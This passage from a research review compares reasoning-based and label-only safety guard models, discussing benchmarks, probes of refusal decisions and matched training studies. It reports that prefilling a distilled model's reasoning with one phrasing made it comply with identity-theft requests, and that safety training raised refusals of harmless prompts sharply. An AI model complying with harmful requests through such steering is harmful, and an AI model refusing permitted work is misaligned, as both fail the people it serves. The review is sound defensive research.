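To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program. It then either answered straight from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to software to run. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the improvement. Working through the plan helped much more, and the software usually did best. A chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results,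 and classifying the request about the dog involves hardly any.

Still, 59 of 182 pairings of a model with a dataset on knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning showed a statistically significant gain. MMLU and its harder successor accounted for 26 of these. Six models also gained on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries where the culprit must have a motive, the means and an opportunity. Some moderation rules also require several conditions to hold at once. A rule on threats, for example, might apply only if a message describes violence, has a real target and isn't quoting someone else. Reasoning might help a guard keep track of these conditions, although there are only three.

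The age of these results is a more serious limitation. Sprague and colleagues tested prompted reasoning in models built before the methods behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1 became common, and they called for models trained more heavily to reason.

### Text classification with newer models

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested nine newer models on five classification datasets between December 2025 and February 2026. On two of them, the models classified news items by topic and questions by the type of answer they call for. On the other three, they judged whether a film review was positive, whether a tweet was ironic and whether a tweet was sarcastic. None of the datasets concerns safety, but all involve labelling short texts, as moderation does.

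The researchers compared direct answers with several kinds of reasoning, including a short chain, a majority vote over several chains, a tree search that explores and scores alternative steps, and a long chain of up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows macro F1, in percent, averaged over the five datasets. Token use includes the input and is relative to a direct answer.

| Method | GPT-5.2: F1 | GPT-5.2: tokens | Qwen3-8B: F1 | Qwen3-8B: tokens |
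|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.3 | 1× | 65.8 | 1× |
| Short chain | 87.1 | 2.1× | 73.9 | 1.7× |
| Majority vote | 87.7 | 13× | 78.0 | 8.1× |
| Tree search | 88.0 | 17× | 69.4 | 30× |
| Long chain | 89.0 | 3.7× | 78.3 | 3.9× |

GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, gained 1.7 points from long reasoning but used nearly four times as many tokens. Qwen3-8B gained far more, but the average does not show which datasets the gain came from. The next table separates irony and sarcasm from the other three datasets and shows how many points of macro F1 each model gained or lost compared with answering directly. Guo and colleagues did not report long-chain results for three of the models.

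| Model | Topic, question type and sentiment: short chain | Long chain | Irony and sarcasm: short chain | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.7 | – | +19.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.7 | – | −9.1 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.8 | +1.8 | +21.5 | +28.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.0 | – | −0.2 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.1 | −0.5 | −3.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +10.5 |
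| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.1 | +2.7 | +5.9 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +3.2 |

On topic, question type and sentiment, reasoning never added as much as three points, as expected on the recognition view. On irony and sarcasm, the effect ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of nearly 29. The largest gains were partly due to poor direct answers. Qwen3-8B's direct answers on sarcasm were right only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. On irony, four worked examples in the prompt raised its direct score from 44.0% to 60.7%, but reasoning still helped, since a short chain with the same examples reached 78.2%.

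Ironic tweets and harmful requests disguised as fiction both mean something other than what their words suggest. One tweet in the set reads "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers." A model took it literally when it answered directly, but a short chain of thought led to the right label. This supports the argument for guards that reason about disguised intent, at least for models that can use the reasoning well.

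Reasoning also produced errors by departing from the dataset's labeling convention. For the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?", the dataset's label is "human", meaning that the answer concerns a person. The model gave that label when it answered directly but chose "description" when it reasoned first. The second label is defensible, since the question does ask for a description, but it breaks the convention. Such errors matter for moderation because safety labels also depend on conventions. A guard model learns these from training on labels, while a model without that training has to guess them from the category names.

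Other tests also show that whether reasoning helps depends on the task. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark that includes 72 domains where extra reasoning brings little or no benefit. Reasoning generally helps with the benchmark's problems in algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tests models on a task closer to a guard's work, spotting inputs designed to subvert a chatbot. It compares models with and without "thinking", the reasoning they write before they answer. Every model had a higher F1 without it. However, the test limited thinking to 1,024 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models and to the "low" setting for GPT models, so it doesn't show how longer reasoning would affect the results.

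### Hard items behind the averages

A defender of reasoning can reply that most messages are easy, so average accuracy can hide a large improvement on the few hard ones. Suppose that 95% of messages are easy, and that a guard labels 98% of these correctly with or without reasoning. On the other 5%, reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%. This halves the guard's mistakes on hard messages but raises its overall accuracy only from 96.1% to 97.1%.

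Results on sentiment analysis fit this view. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), models had a lower average F1 with reasoning than without it on film reviews (86.7% against 91.5%) and Amazon product reviews (71.3% against 74.9%). They scored higher with reasoning on GoEmotions, which requires choosing among many emotions (38.6% against 36.6%). Turning on thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on that dataset, but the gain was small and the models were still often wrong.

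Guards show a similar pattern. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an average F1 on responses of 77.3% for a label-only guard with 2 billion parameters and 76.6% for a reasoning guard with 3 billion. The label-only guard leads on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which supply about two thirds of the text responses. The reasoning guards are narrowly ahead on HarmBench, XSTest and WildGuard, which contain more adversarial or misleading items, but these sets are smaller, so that lead has little effect on a size-weighted average.

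A good average score can also hide poor detection of rare harms. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 language models to name every violation in a post that might contain several. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro F1, which pools all decisions so that common violations dominate, but only 0.54 on macro F1. It often missed rarer violations such as drug abuse or discrimination against disabled people. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so reasoning had not solved this problem.

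*Tool-MCoT* (2026) gives two examples of how reasoning might help on hard items. In one, a meme uses a racial slur in a friendly birthday message. In the other, the hateful meaning depends on recognising a Nazi crematorium in the picture. A model without reasoning got both wrong, and a model that reasoned with the help of a software tool got both right. The tool supplied information about the images, though, so the extra facts may have helped more than the reasoning. Similarly, longer reasoning won't give a text guard the meaning of an unfamiliar slang term for a drug.

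### Distillation when computation is limited

Prompting experiments can't show what a model would do after training on reasoning. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such training in *Scale or Reason?*. They had a teacher model, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, answer every training prompt with its reasoning mode on and again with it off, so the two sets of training data differed only in whether the teacher had reasoned. They then trained student models of five sizes on each set.

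The table gives average scores, in percent, on general-knowledge and language tasks after training on 1.3 million general prompts. "Direct" students learned from answers without reasoning.

| Student size | Multiple choice: direct | Multiple choice: reasoning | Open-ended: direct | Open-ended: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.6 | 43.5 | 24.9 | 41.3 |
| 1.5B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 60.5 |
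| 3B | 72.0 | 75.6 | 52.2 | 64.7 |
| 7B | 79.1 | 84.2 | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| 14B | 82.3 | 90.4 | 66.1 | 74.2 |

Among student models of equal size, reasoning helped on multiple-choice questions from 3 billion parameters upward. But students that reasoned wrote answers about 10 to 15 times as long on these questions, so a developer could use the same computation to train and run a larger student that answers directly. On general multiple-choice questions, a student with 7 billion parameters that answered directly performed about as well as a reasoning student with 3 billion and took a fifth of the computation to train. At equal computation, reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

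To check whether the subject could explain the difference, Boizard and colleagues compared one multiple-choice test with one open-ended test in each of law, programming and physics. The answer format again predicted whether reasoning was worth the extra computation, and the subject mattered much less. This may be because multiple-choice options already contain the answer, so the model only has to recognise it.

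A safe-or-unsafe verdict is a multiple-choice question with two options, and GuardReasoner writes about 15 times as many tokens as its label-only counterpart to answer it. By this argument, an operator who has the compute to run GuardReasoner should first try a larger label-only guard.

The same results also give some support to using reasoning. At fixed sizes of 7 and 14 billion parameters, reasoning added 5 to 8 points on general multiple-choice questions, which matters to an operator whose hardware can't run a larger guard. It is unclear how much of that gain would carry over to a guard. Boizard and colleagues trained their student models on general instructions and tested them on unfamiliar questions, whereas a guard trains on many thousands of labelled examples of the task it will perform. Those labels may already teach it most of what reasoning would add.

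In these experiments, wrong answers also came with traces 1.5 to 2 times as long as those for right answers, and small student models often explored dead ends or restated the problem. Cutting off long traces saved computation but lowered accuracy correspondingly. Mixing reasoning traces with direct answers during training was a better compromise. When traces made up 25% to 50% of the data, students improved substantially in mathematics and still wrote short answers. This approach is closer to using reasoning only in training than to abandoning it.

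### How chatbots decide to refuse

A chatbot makes its own safety decision when it refuses a request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) asked whether thinking contributes to that decision. They tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 2,500 harmful prompts and up to 6,750 harmless ones, and used a vote of four guard models to determine whether each final response was a refusal.

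Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict from the first token of the thinking whether the model would refuse. They measured its accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Because the two groups of prompts were scored separately, the probe could not succeed just by telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A control given only the first word did little better than chance.

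Ri and colleagues next cut each thinking trace short and sampled eight final responses from that point. If q is the share of refusals, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Random coin tosses would average 0.875 with eight samples. After only the first fifth of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as the thinking continued.

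Apparent changes of mind in the text usually made little difference to the outcome. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. The researchers sampled 100 responses from before and after each switch, and in 71% to 92% of cases they found no significant effect on the outcome. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the outcome the same way as the text, so some real deliberation did occur.

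Switching thinking off altogether, the most direct test of its value, left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, three models complied more often with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. Thinking therefore shifted the models' threshold for refusal without clearly improving their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

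Training on safety reasoning often had a similar effect. One method reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. If guards respond to reasoning traces in the same way, higher recall may only mean that the guards flag more content, harmful or not. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning can even reduce recall at strict thresholds.

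### Whether a predictable outcome makes the reasoning idle

A probe that predicts a refusal shows that much of the relevant information is available at the start in a form that a simple classifier can use. The thinking may still play a part, just as a model may need intermediate steps to work out 23 − 20 + 6 even though the answer is fixed before it writes anything. An AUROC of 0.84 also means that, when one refused prompt is paired with one that wasn't refused, the probe ranks about one pair in six incorrectly. Thinking could matter most for those prompts.

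Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for prompts where the thinking trace affects whether a model refuses. They gave four open models 1,946 requests, many of them borderline, and sampled five traces for each request and five responses for each trace. The responses varied much less when they held the trace fixed. A model's internal state before thinking is the same each time for a given prompt, so if one trace ends in refusal and another in compliance, the difference must come from the text the model happened to write. The trace therefore affects the outcome for some prompts.

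In an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied or refused. When the researchers made its reasoning begin with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", it almost always complied. When the reasoning began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", it refused in all 15 attempts. The two openings had similar effects on another student of R1, so both students may have inherited this behavior from R1. The written reasoning affects the outcome in these cases, but it involves little assessment of harm. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually.

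These results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. Yamaguchi and colleagues tracked the decision sentence by sentence only in prompts they had selected because different reasoning traces led to different outcomes. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, most of which had a stable outcome. Both studies also found that the beginning of the thinking can determine what follows.

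A probe may also detect the name a model is about to write rather than the answer it has decided on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models logic puzzles with several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that name 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to find the model's eventual answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it, with probe accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens beforehand to 86% one token beforehand.

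A successful probe may therefore be detecting the next words and not a settled decision. Ri and colleagues' probe reads a state long before the final response, so it can't be detecting the wording of the refusal. But it might be detecting how the thinking is about to open, which can determine the outcome in some models. Their control for the first word doesn't rule this out, because it covers only that word and not the rest of the sentence. Han and colleagues also found a case that favours the settled-decision interpretation. When Qwen3-8B thought about exam questions, its final answer was easier to read from its internal states than the option it was about to mention.

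Even if chatbots decide early whether to refuse, guards may differ. A chatbot is trained both to help and to avoid harm, so it can recognise a harmful request and comply anyway. A guard only has to label the request, so reasoning that doesn't change whether a chatbot complies might still improve a guard's label. The closest evidence from guards is Na's finding that new reasoning traces rarely change the verdict, which is only weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect.

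### GLiGuard

If moderation is recognition, a small network designed for classification should do it well. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built such a network with 0.3 billion parameters. GLiGuard is an encoder, a type of transformer that reads a whole text at once, in both directions, and does not generate text. Its input lists the possible labels, including 14 categories of harm, followed by the message. It scores every label in a single pass. It classifies the message as "unsafe" if the general safety label or any harm category indicates a problem.

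The table compares its average F1, in percent, with the best of six larger guards and with WildGuard, whose training data GLiGuard shares.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 88.7 | 84.1 |

GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds for an input of 64 tokens, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard. Reasoning doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen3Guard also gives its verdict directly but has to generate it as text. The largest guard in the comparison, with 27 billion parameters, averaged only 69.6% on prompts. This qualifies Boizard and colleagues' case for putting computation into a larger model, because a guard's training data can matter more than its size.

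GLiGuard's average on responses depends heavily on one dataset. It scored 84.5% on SafeRLHF, about 20 points above WildGuard, but 74.3% on XSTest, about 20 points below. Without SafeRLHF, its average would be 82.1%, compared with 88.5% for WildGuard.

XSTest tests whether a guard can judge a prompt correctly despite alarming words. Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that such words still mislead GLiGuard when they are harmless, and they want to make it more robust to harmful requests framed as role-play. Defenders of reasoning cite both kinds of message as cases that need it. But WildGuard reached 94.7% on XSTest without writing any reasoning, so GLiGuard's weakness there may come from its small size or its decision rule. The six guards compared with GLiGuard also output only labels, so the comparison can't show how it would fare against a guard that reasons. Na did compare a small guard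 with reasoning guards, and found that LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model that is also an encoder, matched much larger ones.

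## Reasoning and label-only guards compared on the same data

LeanGuard and the guards it matched have different base models, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* acknowledges a similar problem, since its two guards differ in base model and training objective. Sreedhar and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training guards with and without reasoning on the same data. Na did the same but reached a different conclusion.

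### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Suppose a developer trains two copies of one base model on the same labelled messages, one with reasoning traces and labels and the other with labels alone, then runs the same tests on both. Any difference in their scores should come from the traces, but only if some less obvious conditions also hold.

Both copies must be trained on the same items. A filter that discards poor traces may also discard mislabelled messages, because a teacher model is more likely to write a poor trace when the label is wrong. The cleaner data would improve even a guard trained only on labels.

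Each copy also needs enough training. Na's run made about 8,000 updates to the model, while GuardReasoner's first stage made about 1,000. If Liu and colleagues trained their label-only control the same way as that first stage, too little training may explain why it scored so far below Na's at 1 billion parameters.

Training runs also vary by chance, so a small gap is weak evidence until researchers repeat both runs with different random seeds. Even a well-matched comparison measures the combined effect of reasoning and the teacher's knowledge. Separating the two would require another control, such as training on the teacher's keywords without its argument.

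Finally, a guard can benefit from training on traces, from writing out its reasoning in use, or from both. Let F(a, b) be the F1 of a guard trained on a and used in mode b. The total gain is then

F(traces, written) − F(labels, direct) = [F(traces, direct) − F(labels, direct)] + [F(traces, written) − F(traces, direct)]

The first bracket is the gain from training on traces, and the second is the gain from writing out the reasoning. Measuring them separately requires a guard that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning.

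### NVIDIA's results on a fixed taxonomy

Sreedhar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, which has about 87,000 training items. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces after being given each exchange, the list of harm categories and the correct labels, so its traces are rationalizations, like GuardReasoner's. The researchers read 100 of them and found frequent repetition, needless length and mentions of the supplied labels. They then used text-matching rules and a judge model to identify bad traces, and had R1 rewrite them.

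They also trained a dual-mode guard. A random half of its training items had traces, and the other half had only labels. A marker at the start of each input signaled whether the model should reason. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged with equal weight over five sets of prompts and four sets of responses.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts | Responses | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 79.8 | 74.3 | 77.4 |
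| Labels only | 83.4 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Full traces | 84.6 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| One-sentence traces | 84.2 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Dual-mode, answering directly | 84.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Dual-mode, writing its reasoning | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

Training on labels alone added 5.8 points, and training on full reasoning traces added another 0.9. General reasoning skill did not make up for a lack of training on safety data. A Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 68.4%, nine points below the ordinary version.

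The 0.9-point gain comes from two of the nine sets. With full traces, F1 rose from 72.4% to 79.3% on OpenAI Moderation and from 87.9% to 93.8% on XSTest. On the other seven sets, the label-only guard averaged 84.1% and the reasoning guard 83.4%. The label-only guard's largest lead was on responses from AEGIS 2.0, NVIDIA's own dataset of labelled exchanges, where it scored 81.2% and the reasoning guard 77.0%.

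The gain on XSTest fits the argument that reasoning helps a guard classify text correctly despite alarming words. These guards weren't trained on data from XSTest or OpenAI Moderation, which also fits the claim that reasoning helps with unfamiliar material. But they weren't trained on AEGIS 2.0 data either, and reasoning hurt there. With the same weights, the dual-mode guard scored 81.2% on AEGIS responses when it answered directly and 75.7% when it reasoned. A guard trained on full traces from AEGIS reached 84.4%, so reasoning may lead a guard away from labelling conventions it hasn't learned.

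### How large the gaps are beside the noise

Sreedhar and colleagues sampled four outputs for every test item. For the guard trained on full traces, the average F1 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across these repetitions, so sampling variation doesn't explain the 0.9-point gap. However, the two guards come from separate training runs, and the standard deviation doesn't include variation between runs.

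The closest estimate of that variation comes from guards trained on four random subsets of 5,000 items, whose averages had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If single runs vary that much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points (0.5 × √2), so a gap of 0.9 points could easily arise by chance. The dual-mode guard's lead of 1.5 points would be less likely to. This estimate is rough because guards trained on the full dataset should vary less than guards trained on different subsets. The researchers give no measure of spread for the label-only guard.

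They repeated the main comparisons with Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, and found a larger gain. These are the average F1 scores, in percent, with the dual-mode results split into the two parts of the gain:

| Base model | Labels only | Dual-mode, direct | Dual-mode, written | Gain from training on traces | Gain from writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 84.7 | 84.6 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
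| Gemma-3-4B | 80.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

A Gemma guard trained only to reason also scored 83.0%, 2.3 points more than the label-only version. The Llama results support using reasoning only in training, since the dual-mode guard did no better when it wrote out its reasoning. The Gemma guard lost more than half of its gain when it answered directly. A smaller model may need to write out its reasoning more than a larger one does, but a comparison of two models from different families can't establish that.

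Training Gemma on WildGuardMix labels alone lowered its F1 from 71.3% to 65.7% on OpenAI Moderation and from 71.8% to 67.2% on ToxicChat. The model seems to have learned WildGuardMix's conventions at the expense of other datasets. Training with traces raised the scores to 75.8% and 72.7%, so traces may help by reducing this effect.

### Trace length and delay

R1's original traces averaged about 15 sentences, or 300 tokens. Sreedhar and colleagues had R1 shorten them to fixed lengths between one and ten sentences, then trained a guard on each version. Length made little difference on these benchmarks, and single sentences of about 15 tokens worked as well as full traces. (Full traces did better when the safety rules changed at run time.)

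A single sentence can state the decisive fact about a message but has little room for an argument. Wadhwa and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained small models on 15 key words from each trace. In both cases, the benefit may come from pointing the model to the relevant facts. If so, it would be misleading to call it a benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

Short traces also save time. On a server with eight A100 processors, the label-only guard took 19 milliseconds per item. Writing one sentence of reasoning took about 26 milliseconds (35% longer), and full reasoning took about 51 (171% longer). These are averages from processing many items at once. A single message can take much longer because the model has to produce the tokens of a trace one after another.

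### Whether reasoning reduces the need for data

Labelled safety data is expensive, so a method that needs less of it would be useful even if it were no more accurate. Sreedhar and colleagues report that reasoning guards need far fewer examples than guards without reasoning. They base this on a guard trained on 5,000 traces, which averaged 84.2%, compared with 84.1% for the guard trained on the full set.

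However, they did not train a label-only guard on the same 5,000 items. More traces from WildGuardMix added little after the first 5,000, but the same might be true of labels. In Na's experiments, the accuracy of LeanGuard, which was trained without traces, also rose steeply at first and then levelled off. It reached 81.4% with a quarter of the training data and 82.9% with all of it.

Training a guard on less data can also lower its score on one test much more than its average. When Sreedhar and colleagues cut a reasoning guard's AEGIS 2.0 training data to 5,000 items, its average fell only from 84.6% to 84.1%, but its F1 on AEGIS's own responses fell from 84.4% to 74.0%. An operator with particular labelling conventions may therefore need many more examples than they would expect from the average.

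The study also gives two very different scores for guards trained on 500 traces, 82.8% and 74.6%. The difference lies in how long the guards trained. With batches of 32 items, the runs compare as follows:

| Traces | Passes through the data | Updates (approx.) | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, mean of four random subsets | 5 | 80 | 74.6 |
| 500, one fixed subset | 50 | 780 | 82.8 |
| 5,000, mean of four random subsets | 5 | 780 | 84.0 |
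| Full set | 5 | 13,600 | 84.1 |

The guard scored 74.6% after 80 updates, lower than Llama 3.1 8B before any guard training, so that score mostly reflects a run that was too short. When both runs had about 780 updates, training on ten times as many traces added only 1.2 points. The evidence for small datasets is therefore stronger than 74.6% suggests, although the 50-pass run used only one subset. These results don't show an advantage for reasoning, because nobody trained a label-only guard on the 500 items for 50 passes.

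Other guards trained on traces kept improving with more data. Sai and colleagues trained their latent guard, CoLaGuard, on 8,000, 30,000 and 127,000 examples. Going from 8,000 to 30,000 raised F1 by 2.0 points on responses and 0.5 on prompts, and going to 127,000 added another 0.2 and 1.1. This may be because latent reasoning takes more data to learn. The variety of the data may matter too, since CoLaGuard's came from four datasets and Sreedhar and colleagues' subsets came from one. When Liu and colleagues added BeaverTails to GuardReasoner's other three datasets, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on prompts rose from 77.8% to 80.4%.

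### LeanGuard and the removal of reasoning

Na's June 2026 study used GuardReasoner's training data, in which each exchange has three labels and a reasoning trace. Na trained two versions of the same base model, one to write the trace and then the labels, and the other to write only the labels. Both versions used the same data, optimiser and schedule, with one pass through the data and three random seeds each. The table gives the average F1 in percent over 13 benchmarks.

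| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 0.22B | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 0.395B | – | 82.90 |

Removing the reasoning made no measurable difference for Llama, but it raised F1 by seven points for T5, an older model. Na attributes the T5 gain partly to exposure bias, in which a model trained on a teacher's text has to continue from its own mistakes when it writes. Na therefore treats the T5 result as secondary evidence.

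The Llama result doesn't rule out a small benefit from reasoning. Scores varied across seeds by a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. If both versions varied that much, a real gain of up to about 0.8 points could have gone undetected with three runs of each. Training for only one pass, which might be too little for a model to learn to reason well, seems unlikely to have mattered much, since Liu and colleagues trained the same base model for three passes and reached 81.0% before DPO, about the same as Na's 81.35%. Na's conclusion extends the finding to 3 billion parameters, but the paper reports only the score of the released GuardReasoner-3B (82.50%) at that size, not a matched pair.

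LeanGuard is a ModernBERT encoder with three small classifiers on top, one for each label. It scored at least as high as GuardReasoner-1B on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. Because ModernBERT is newer than Llama 3.2 and was pretrained differently, Na uses this result to claim only that a small label-only guard is sufficient. For the claim about reasoning, Na relies on the matched Llama pair.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of a reasoning guard's computation. Na multiplies the ratio of model sizes, about three, by the number of tokens the reasoning guard generates, as if every token required a new pass over the whole message. But language models normally store their earlier results and process only the new token. With stored results, a 1.24-billion-parameter guard that reads 500 tokens and generates 250 does about five times as much arithmetic as LeanGuard. The difference in delay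 can be much larger, because the reasoning guard has to generate those 250 tokens one at a time.

### Robustness to wrong labels

Na also argues that a heavier reasoning guard isn't more robust, based on recall at a low false-positive rate and on the effect of training-label errors, which are common in safety data. To test the latter, Na changed a random share of the labels and retrained two label-only models. The scores are average F1 in percent.

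| Labels corrupted | LeanGuard | T5-base, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels corrupted, roughly half as much as T5. This test used a single seed, so LeanGuard's starting score differs from 82.90%. With 10% of its labels corrupted, LeanGuard matched a GuardReasoner-1B trained on the original labels, which scored 82.05% in Na's tests.

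The experiment shows that LeanGuard tolerates random errors in its training labels, but not that a reasoning guard tolerates them less well, because Na trained no reasoning guard on the corrupted labels. A proper test would have the teacher write new traces for the changed labels, since the old traces would support the original ones. The new traces might make the guard less tolerant by teaching it bad arguments, or more tolerant if their strained reasoning made the wrong labels harder to learn. Real annotators' mistakes also tend to fall on ambiguous messages and repeat the same misjudgment, so they are harder for a model to average out than random errors.

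### A comparison that starts from GuardReasoner

*RealGuard* includes a third matched comparison. The researchers further trained finished GuardReasoner models on the same data, either with written reasoning or with labels alone. The F1 scores below are in percent, and "harm" is the average of the prompt and response scores.

| Size | Harm: reasoning | Harm: labels only | Refusals: reasoning | Refusals: labels only |
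|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 78.7 | 79.0 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| 3B | 79.9 | 80.7 | 88.6 | 87.6 |
| 8B | 80.7 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 87.4 |

Writing out the reasoning did not improve harm classification at any model size, but it improved detection of chatbot refusals by one to two points. Averaged over all three tasks, the reasoning versions were slightly ahead at 1 and 8 billion parameters and slightly behind at 3 billion. Each figure comes from a single run. Every model had already learned from GuardReasoner's reasoning traces, and the label-only versions may have kept some of that learning. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of writing out the reasoning than about the effect of training on it.

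RealGuard's latent reasoning outperformed training on labels alone from the same starting point by 1.2 to 2.1 points across the three tasks. This is some evidence that extra internal computation helps even where written reasoning does not, though it again comes from only one run of each version.

### Why the two main studies differ

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves a guard and Na concludes that it doesn't, but their results for Llama models hardly conflict. A gain of 0.9 points from one pair of runs and a difference of −0.07 points from three pairs are both consistent with a true gain of about half a point. Both studies also found that a guard that answers directly can do as well as one that writes out its reasoning. The 2.3-point gain for Gemma is harder to reconcile with Na's result.

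The difference in training data is the most likely explanation. Sreedhar and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix alone, and most of Gemma's gain came on three other benchmarks: OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and JailbreakBench, which contains responses to attempts to get around safeguards. Na's guards were trained on four datasets, including ToxicChat, so traces were less necessary to prevent them from learning one dataset's conventions. If this is right, training on more varied labels could provide much of the same benefit as traces. Nobody has tested this directly by training both reasoning and label-only guards on one dataset and then on several.

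The choice and weighting of tests also affect the average scores. Sreedhar and colleagues weight their nine sets equally, so a six-point gain on XSTest adds about 0.7 points to the average. Na weights the sets within each task by size, so the same gain on XSTest's 446 harm-labelled responses would add only about 0.1 points. ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which both supplied training data, together make up roughly 40% of Na's items for judging harm.

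Model size is a less convincing explanation. Na's Llama was much smaller than the models in the NVIDIA study, and small models may be worse at reasoning, but the smaller model in the NVIDIA study gained more than the larger one. The teachers also differed, with R1 used in one study and GPT-4o in the other. Trace length probably matters little, because single-sentence traces worked well.

### Whether the benchmarks are hard enough

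According to Na, the result could mean either that moderation doesn't need reasoning or that current benchmarks aren't hard enough to show its benefit. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B even when it read at most 512 tokens of each input, so most test items must be short or have the decisive content near the start. Some test sets also leave almost no room for improvement. Every guard that Sreedhar and colleagues trained scored at least 99% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts.

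Na also reports that a single line through LeanGuard's internal states separates harmful from harmless items well, with an AUROC of 0.926, and takes this as a sign that the task has no serial structure that reasoning could help with. This is weak evidence, because training had shaped those states to be separable in this way.

On two other benchmarks, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, the guards in both studies score only about 65% to 80%. These low scores don't prove that the items require reasoning, because differing labeling conventions and wrong labels, like those that Liu and colleagues' annotators corrected, also lower scores.

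A better test would use items that are hard to label at a glance but have a clear label once someone works through them. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that combine conditions, and cases where the guard has to look something up. Sreedhar and colleagues found a larger gain from reasoning, about three points, when the guard had to apply rules supplied at run time.

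## What reinforcement learning adds to distilled reasoning

Reinforcement learning (RL) brought very large gains in mathematics, but guard models have less room to improve. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already brings them to an average F1 of roughly 80% to 85%, and some of their remaining errors come from disputed labels. The useful comparison is therefore between a guard trained with SFT alone and the same guard after RL.

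### YuFeng-XGuard with and without RL

Researchers at Alibaba made this comparison in January 2026 with YuFeng-XGuard, a verdict-first guard with 8 billion parameters. The guard reads the instructions and the text to be judged, together written X. It then outputs one token for the category, y_cls, where "safe" is one of the categories, and an explanation, y_reason. SFT maximises

log P(y_cls | X) + log P(y_reason | y_cls, X)

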